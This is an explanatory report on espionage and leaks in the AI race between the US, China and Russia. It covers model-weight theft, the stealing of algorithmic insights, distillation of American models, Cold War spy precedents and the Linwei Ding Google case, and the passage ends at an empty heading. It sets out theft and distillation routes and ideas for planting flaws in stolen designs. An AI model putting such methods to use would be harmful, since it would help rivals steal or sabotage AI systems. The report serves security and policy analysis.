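# Secrecy, espionage and leaks in the AI competition between the United States, China and Russia

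## What can leak from an AI developer and who guards it

The governments of the United States, China and Russia treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic asset, so each tries to keep its own designs secret and to learn through espionage what its rivals have. The contest centres on frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time. A small number of private companies build them, so engineers with ordinary employment contracts can become targets of foreign intelligence services.

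### How developers build a frontier model

Most of a model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made. Developers collect and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. They then feed the data to the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This stage, pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Finally, they connect the model to a chat interface, content filters and other software, and release it.

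Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control, where customers can send questions and get answers. Either kind of developer may keep its training methods secret.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest share goes to compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and the rest goes to data, algorithms and the people who devise them.

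### What a rival gains from each kind of leak

Five things can leave such a company: weights, algorithmic insights, code and chip designs, model outputs, and people.

Weights are the most concentrated of these because one file embodies everything that went into training, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024). For OpenAI's GPT-4, that meant thousands of chip-years of computing and a reported $78 million. A thief skips all of that but, by RAND's account, still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that exists before training starts. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and running a model of that era cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Frontier weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because a copy on its way out is easier to notice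 than a stolen document. Even so, RAND knew of one leading model that had already leaked irretrievably, and arguably a second. It cited press accounts of leaks involving a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

At half a cent per thousand tokens, a spy agency could cheaply run a stolen model for a few analysts. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could use one to undercut OpenAI, because it lacks the chips to serve millions of customers. The blog post is informal and, by its own description, hastily written, but it has a useful list of what weights are good for. A thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or, if the model was stolen before its release, set it to work on AI research. The weights mostly don't contain the know-how for building the next model. Banerjee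 also argues that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, a stolen frontier model is worth little more than a free one.

That know-how is called algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that some insights are worth more than any single model because a rival can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. The report's example of such an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method in which people's preferences steer the model. A rival that obtained the method before it was published would not have gained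 a model to run, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

An insight of this kind can fit into a few sentences, so someone can reveal it in a phone call or at a party, where monitoring of network traffic won't catch it. However, the thief needs compute, data and engineers to use it. Its value may also be short-lived, because some techniques give an advantage for only weeks before somebody else finds them independently. A stolen training method therefore seems worth far more to China, which has strong AI companies of its own, than to a state without them, which might do better to resell it.

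Other know-how is too long to memorise. A custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a rival who copies the code avoids having to write and debug it, but must still adapt it to its own machines. An FBI official quoted by the law firm Steptoe in *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage* named source code, manufacturing processes and research data as frequent targets. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, David Feith counts the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML among the firms that Chinese intelligence has reason to target. Anyone who obtains a chip design still needs the machines that print and etch the circuits, which is why Feith wants controls on that equipment as well as on finished chips.

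AI developers sell their models' outputs, so a rival can collect them and use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The rival needs only a customer's access, not the model's weights. It does need its own base model to train, and distillation can't directly push that model past the best existing ones, since it requires a stronger model to copy from. Developers can make the copying slower and easier to notice, but they can't prevent it entirely unless they stop selling outputs.

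People can also leak secrets, including when they move between countries. The ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank on technology policy, acknowledges that such movement of talent is legitimate and even beneficial. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through personal contact, as the top threat to algorithmic insights. Its methods include bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job and drawing out a talkative researcher at a conference. Someone who changes sides brings undocumented knowledge, such as which experiments failed, but can't bring the employer's computing clusters and knows only what the job required. The RAND report therefore emphasises compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only the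 part needed for their work.

### The agencies

Counterintelligence is defense against foreign intelligence services, including the people they recruit inside companies. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the lead agency for this work within the United States, and it lists advanced technologies among the assets it protects. ITIF argues that shifting priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft.

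The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends computer systems that matter to national security. It founded an AI security centre in 2023 after an agency study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the term that federal agencies have recently adopted for AI. Its stated remit covers government security systems and the defence industry, so it deals with companies that sell chatbots to the public mainly as partners.

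The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the American intelligence agencies. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a memorandum of June 5, 2026, in which President Trump told the FBI, the intelligence director's office and others to build close relationships with AI developers. He also told the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with the developers to prevent the theft or copying of models.

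The Commerce Department administers most export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. It also houses an AI testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), known in early 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses its new name and describes its work as testing American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and assessing adversaries' systems. It recently assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

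China's main civilian intelligence service is the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which both spies abroad and hunts spies at home. Russia divides that work between the Federal Security Service (FSB), which handles domestic security and counterintelligence, and the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), which collects intelligence abroad. The GRU is the Russian military's intelligence arm. ITIF describes a Chinese system in which state agencies and nominally private firms collect intelligence together, which can make it hard to tell whether a thief was working for a government, an employer or himself.

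### Why companies hold the secrets

The US government paid for the laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and decided who could enter them. Soviet spies got in anyway, but the state was guarding its own property. Feith complains that the country's counterintelligence habits are still suited to government-run laboratories, while the staff of today's AI laboratories travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors and cloud providers.

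Much of the difference comes from how AI is funded. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that frontier models require extraordinary amounts of investment and have caused shortages of chips and memory. Most of the commercial laboratories have debt-to-income ratios that few other industries would tolerate. Private investors supply the capital because they expect sales, and customers must be able to reach a model over the internet at any hour. RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate the model. Bomb designs did not have this constraint because the public never needed to use them.

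Many government facilities require employees to hold citizenship and to have no close friends or family in an adversary state whom someone could threaten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that rules like these would severely hurt recruitment and slow research at AI companies. The companies are thus poorly placed to defend themselves against a determined state, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that no single company can handle such attackers alone.

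### Grades of evidence

Claims about AI espionage rest on very different footings, and it helps to sort them into five grades.

- Court finding. A judge or jury has weighed evidence that the defence could challenge. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei (Leon) Ding, a former Google engineer, of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. The latter means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. An indictment, by contrast, is only the prosecution's account.
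- Agency assessment. Officials publish a conclusion and usually withhold the intelligence behind it. An example is the September 2026 warning by the NSA, FBI and CISA that six China-based companies had copied American models on a large scale, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported.
- Company report. The firm knows its own records best and chooses what to disclose. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in compute for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that the figure left out earlier research. Analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.
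- Press report from unnamed sources. The journalist knows who is speaking and the reader does not, so confidence depends on the outlet's record and on whether others confirm the story.
- Inference. Somebody reasons from known facts to an unseen one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) contains a clear case: at least two frontier companies have lost research secrets to theft, and the paper judges that many more thefts have probably gone unreported, given how weak the companies' defences are.

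The order is a rough guide to reliability. A careful inference from public data can be sounder than an agency's unsupported claim. A court decides only the charges before it, so a conviction for economic espionage does not by itself prove that a foreign service directed the thief.

Claims of theft are hard to check, partly because an agency that explains how it knows something may lose the source. RAND ran into this problem when it compiled its list of ways to steal model weights. For a small number of advanced methods, it had no public evidence that states had used them and relied on the word of several experts. Stealing data also leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and the known cases over-represent thieves who were caught. A rival's sudden progress doesn't show whether it stole anything, because a Chinese model that matches an American one may owe its abilities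 to stolen methods, distillation, published papers or its makers' own work, and often to a mixture of these.

Everyone who supplies evidence also has interests of their own. Security agencies gain budgets and powers when a threat looks large. CAISI assesses Chinese models, but its mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. An AI company may win government protection by accusing a foreign competitor of copying, and has reason to keep quiet if it lost secrets through its own carelessness. Officials who talk to reporters anonymously may be promoting one side of a policy dispute, and accused governments have strong reasons to deny the accusations. Feith, who argues for tighter controls on China, opens his testimony with an imagined war over Taiwan.

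Security firms have the most obvious stake, and they sometimes declare it. Three of the people who wrote *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the firm's market. RAND gave this disclosure to the outside reviewers and asked them to look for signs that the firm's interest had shaped the results.

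## Two Cold War precedents, the stolen bomb design and the doctored technology

Experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Two Cold War episodes involved espionage. In the 1940s Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb, and in the 1980s the United States let Soviet spies collect technology that it had sabotaged. Participants in both have since spoken publicly and some archives have opened, so outsiders can check these stories better than most current claims about AI.

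### What the atomic spies passed on

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear chain reactions before any spy helped them. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that 10 kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb, starting from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly, the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Soviet researchers learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far the American and German programmes had advanced, according to a summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, as The New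 York Review of Books relates.

Spies had by then delivered better information. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and John Cairncross, an Englishman spying for Moscow, passed on its report that autumn. Nobody acted on it for almost a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's police and intelligence services, suspected that information this good was a trap. Stalin ordered a research project only in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, read the British report soon afterwards and judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

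Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, went to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. Holloway credits him with telling Soviet scientists that some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, which can set off a slowly assembled bomb too early, and with describing the solution, a bomb in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium inward (implosion). The Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment on, so they hadn't known about the problem. In September 1945 Fuchs reported to his courier, Harry Gold, on American production of uranium-235 and plutonium, and a month later Beria received a detailed plan of the implosion bomb, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Fuchs wasn't the only source. In an interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes also discussed the cases of Julius Rosenberg and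 David Greenglass.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by deciphering a wartime message from the Soviet mission in New York. British police arrested him in February 1950 and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounts. By then the stolen design had been in Moscow for more than four years, and the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

### How much time the theft saved

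The device the Soviet Union exploded on August 29, 1949 was a copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, though Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact one, since reproducing every detail would have cost more. Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to finish quickly and chose the American design because they had information about it.

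Fuchs is often said to have sped up the Soviet bomb programme by two years. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, an article in a popular magazine, calls that a conservative estimate. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on lessons from the atomic spies, also concludes that the spies most likely sped up the programme. Holloway was more cautious in his interview, saying that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly, and he didn't estimate the delay.

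Any estimate of the time the stolen design saved is uncertain because the Soviet Union lacked more than a design. Almost four years passed between the arrival of the implosion plan and the test, and producing the plutonium took much of that time. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Khariton had helped to find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If both estimates are right, that uranium oxide saved about half as much time as everything Fuchs handed over.

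Larger uranium deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946, but engineers later had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project that year. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 searched for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and plutonium production.

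The Soviet leadership also had to decide that the bomb was worth this effort, and espionage didn't persuade it. As late as May 1945, after years of receiving stolen reports, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The bombing had shown every government, without any need for espionage, that such a weapon worked. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, counts that knowledge as an incalculable advantage for the Soviet scientists.

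Having more stolen material didn't always put a team ahead. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem and gave the material to only one. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, produced the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. Holloway knows of no evidence that intelligence contributed to that design.

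### The CIA's estimate of 1949

American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb. In October 1946 the CIA's estimates office predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, Steury writes, its projections became more precise and less accurate. By July 1948 the office considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" one, according to the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It repeated the projection on August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, analysts were still writing "mid-1953" three days before President Truman announced the test.

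The most probable date was thus almost four years too late. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) compared the test with the mid-1950 date instead, which reduces the error to about ten months. Even that date was meant to be cautious, according to a State Department note on the July 1, 1949 estimate. Because military planners wanted a margin of safety, the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast.

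Much of the error came from estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign ore and restricted exports of equipment, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. The analysts assumed that this shortage would limit Soviet progress. In late 1946 a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. The CIA calculated that the calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Known Soviet reserves couldn't support a project that large, but the analysts didn't change their estimate of the reserves and concluded that the programme was going badly.

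One of the CIA's scientists later blamed hubris. Steury offers two other explanations: the analysts were physicists and engineers who trusted hard data over informants' reports, and the office gave the subject little attention. Of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt solely with the Soviet bomb. The office also based its timetable for the Soviet program on the American project and assumed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on it. CIA analysts still held that view in July 1950, five months after Fuchs's arrest.

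Some of the evidence that misled them was true. The CIA had learned that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress on the bomb. Kurchatov had originally promised one for 1947, so the 1949 test was well behind Moscow's schedule, even though it came years earlier than the Americans expected.

### The Farewell operation

By 1970 the Soviet Union lagged badly in computers and microelectronics, and its security and intelligence service, the KGB, set up a branch called Directorate T to collect Western research. The branch's officers abroad were known as Line X. Gus Weiss, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council, describes how they worked in *Duping the Soviets* (1996), an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. About a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence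 officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Export controls added to the pressure to steal. After President Nixon barred sales of the most powerful computers in 1974, Soviet engineers had to build their own, with whatever help Line X could give.

Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer, evaluated the material Line X collected. In 1981 he began passing KGB documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. The documents, some 4,000 in all, contained the names of more than 200 Line X officers and over 100 leads to their recruits. They also showed which technologies the KGB had obtained and which it still wanted. It had obtained about two-thirds to three-quarters of what its customers had requested. President Mitterrand told Reagan about the source in July 1981.

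In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the agency itself supply Line X, using the list of unmet requests. By Weiss's account, CIA officers compared the list with export licence applications and other intelligence, American companies helped to prepare the products, and the altered goods then went into channels the KGB was collecting from. The goods had to look genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss reports that doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

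Weiss thought the plan would succeed even if a double agent betrayed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected, including the genuine material. Beria's behaviour in 1941 lends this some support, as he doubted an authentic report because it seemed too good. But doubt has less effect on a recipient who can test the material. Kurchatov recognised that the British report was sound because he knew the physics. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, has said that the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases.

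It is hard to say how much damage the altered goods did. Weiss, who had proposed the operation, calls it a great success that the Soviets never detected, but Thomas Reed, who served with him on the National Security Council, wrote in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Soviets came to realize they had been stealing bogus technology. If Weiss is right, the failures must have looked like ordinary breakdowns in an economy that he says had poor quality control, so a broken turbine is weak evidence of sabotage.

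The CIA also used the documents to brief NATO governments on Line X. By Weiss's account, this led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X operations in Europe collapsed. The collapse closed the channel through which the altered goods had travelled, so the United States could not expose the network and keep feeding it altered goods. Vetrov killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park, investigators then discovered his spying, and the Soviet state executed him in 1983.

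### The pipeline story

The best-known claim about the operation is that it blew up a gas pipeline in Siberia. Reed wrote that the KGB tried to steal control software from a Canadian supplier, and that the CIA, with Canadian help, arranged for it to get a doctored version. After a delay, the software was to reset pumps and valves until the pressure burst the joints and welds. Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, he told a reporter that the explosion happened in the summer of 1982 and that the CIA had approved publication.

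Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region in 1982, called the story rubbish in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered only one explosion that year, in April, near Tobolsk. By his account, workers had laid a pipe without the bend and weights it needed, so it rose out of the marsh on a warm day, shrank in the cold at night and snapped. The fire spread to a second pipe, but nobody was hurt and crews repaired the damage in a day. The pipes supplied the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, not Western Europe.

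A former KGB official has reasons to deny an American success, so his word doesn't settle much. The gaps in the American evidence are a stronger reason for doubt. Weiss, writing eight years before Reed, mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no software and no explosion. Reed recalled that Weiss told worried colleagues in the White House to ignore the blast, but Weiss died shortly before Reed's book came out. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the story as fact and dates the explosion to around Halloween, then acknowledges that the archive had found no government documents about it. CIA approval to publish doesn't confirm the story either, since an agency can clear a story because it reveals no secrets.

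The dates also cast doubt on the story. Weiss made his proposal in January 1982, so for an explosion that summer, the CIA would have had about half a year to alter the software, get it to the KGB and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. The export pipeline can't have been the target, because construction began only in mid-1982 and it carried no gas to Europe until January 1984, according to *The CIA Says it Blew up a Russian Gas Pipeline in 1982*. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage don't mention the attack, and that technical experts think such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of the time. It concludes that the attack never happened. That seems most likely, although the broader programme of altered goods probably did exist.

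### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Compute plays much the same part in AI as uranium did in the bomb project, because a stolen model or training method is useless without it. The 1949 estimate is a reason not to infer from American chip controls that China must be far behind. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found what it needed once it looked. Chips are harder to get, because a country can't prospect for them and has to build an extremely difficult industry, buy through intermediaries or smuggle. Even so, a shortage of inputs only shows what a rival will find difficult, and analysts still need direct evidence of what it has built.

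A stolen bomb design kept its value much longer than most AI secrets do. The implosion plan that reached Beria in 1945 worked just as well in 1949. If the compute that AI algorithms need keeps halving every eight months, a training method stolen and used four years later would need roughly 64 times as much compute as a competitor's current methods. A spy service that wants to keep up therefore needs continuing access, and each new contact gives counterintelligence another chance to detect the spying.

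Unlike Los Alamos, AI developers also expose their work to paying customers. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

State laboratories and companies do differ in security, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that AI companies measure their security against technology start-ups when they should measure it against national defence projects. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the alternative, with fortress-like data centres, armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks, and information divided among laboratories. The Manhattan Project also had guards and compartmentalised information, but they didn't stop Fuchs, whose job required him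 to know how the bomb worked. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the project couldn't be selective about talent during the war and that several agencies split its counterintelligence work. AI companies competing for a small number of researchers have a similar hiring problem. The atomic spies mostly acted from ideology, while money probably matters more in a private industry where a well-placed employee can sell what he knows.

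Deliberately leaking flawed designs would be harder with AI than it was with turbines. The CIA knew what the KGB wanted and controlled some of its supply routes. A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model the same day and see how well it performs, so a planted flaw would work only if it stayed hidden during those first tests. A false training recipe is more promising, because the rival might use weeks of scarce compute before finding that it doesn't work. A company could also alter the outputs it sends to a suspected copier. But it would have to keep the false version away from its own engineers and honest customers, and a rival that hires one of those engineers can ask which method the company really uses.

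## Linwei Ding and the Google AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI computers while he was looking for work in China and preparing to start a company there. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft in January 2026. Seven months later, the trial judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. Because the case went to a full trial, much more of the evidence is public than in most accusations of AI espionage.

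### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets large numbers of chips run AI jobs together, so he had access to many internal documents about it. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), a revised and expanded set of charges, he began uploading confidential material to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022 and continued periodically until May 2, 2023. He copied the material into the notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

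Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three cover the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs itself: the internal specifications of the chip's main parts, the design of the machines that hold the chips, and the software that divides work among them. Two cover the machines and software Google built around graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers.

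The files included neither a model's weights nor a recipe for training one, so a rival couldn't have used them to run Gemini, Google's own AI model. But they might have saved it time in building a supercomputer to train its own models. The software designs for GPUs look more useful to a start-up than the TPU specifications, which require a chip manufacturer. A business plan that Ding discussed in February 2023 called for buying a large number of Nvidia GPUs.

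Published page counts differ widely because some include only the pages alleged to contain trade secrets. Ding copied 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, and prosecutors argued that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, counts only the pages with alleged secrets and puts them at "more than two thousand."

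### Two start-ups in China

Ding's dealings in China began as a job hunt. According to The Wire China, which reported on the trial, he started exchanging messages with a Chinese recruiter in August 2020. Between 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One turned him down because he had too little experience developing GPUs. Technical staff at another worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. Google's documents may be hard to use elsewhere for the same reason, since they describe systems that no other company has.

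In May 2022, the month of his first upload, Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, the head of Rongshu, a private Beijing start-up. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal document library. Ding, who was still working at Google and copying the documents, put him off until his return to China. He added that the documents were confidential but that knowledge wasn't, once someone had left the job.

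From late October 2022, Ding spent five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. Several large venture capital firms heard the pitch in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu at the end of April.

By May 30 he was acting as chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds new companies in return for a share of them. Prosecutors said he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said he set up an email address in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, used it to give himself a reference, and submitted a demonstration video that showed Google's technology. MiraclePlus accepted him, and an affiliate took seven percent of Zhisuan.

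Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing on November 24, 2023. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Five days later, he circulated a Zhisuan document that described the plan as replicating and upgrading Google's platform, then adapting it to Chinese conditions.

### How Google noticed

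On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security staff noticed. Some of the files held information about employees, so the staff suspected he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

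Ding then downloaded the earlier files to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. On December 29 Google received a tip about his presentation in Beijing. It cut off his access, reviewed his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him that March.

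The evidence was therefore in Google's logs for 19 months before anyone looked at it, and they looked only because Ding had publicly advertised his company. A thief who passed the same files to an intelligence service would have had no reason to advertise.

### The two offences

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised the number to seven, one for each category of secrets, and added seven counts of economic espionage over the same material.

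| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the thief expects to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not an element |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
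| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
| Judge, 2026 | Upheld the verdict | Acquitted on all seven |

Ding asked the court to dismiss the economic espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to one. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025. He held that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure.

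Chhabria also distinguished China's government from China as a country. An engineer doesn't help the state merely by hoping that Chinese industry will prosper, and the judge called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the government rather than himself. He let the charges go to trial mainly because of a Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and city governments, since a plan to serve them directly could meet the test.

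### The trial and the verdict

The trial lasted 11 days. In their closing argument, prosecutors matched the uploads to Ding's business activities and told the jury that he took more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Their expert witnesses testified that the files would have let him skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

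Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes that he had never used, sold or passed on. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anybody. The defence also argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets, because a company must take reasonable measures to protect those, and more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in patents. The indictment describes much tighter control, with access limited to staff whose duties related to the subject. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. The jurors evidently thought Google's precautions were reasonable, which is a much lower standard than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

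### The evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state

Nearly all of this evidence is from late 2023. In early November Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, might help invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. The next day he met officials of a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also agreed with a university institute in Sichuan to apply jointly for national and provincial research projects. Ding's presentation in Beijing listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry's think tank as prospective customers.

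A slide deck that Ding circulated on November 17 cited both a 2017 notice on AI from the State Council (China's central government) and more recent rules on generative AI that encourage home-grown chips and software. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme. Such programmes offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge to China from abroad. Ding wrote that his product would help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. A Zhisuan memo of December 14 set out a plan to sell to government agencies and universities.

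The Justice Department argued from this that Ding meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

### Why the judge found it insufficient

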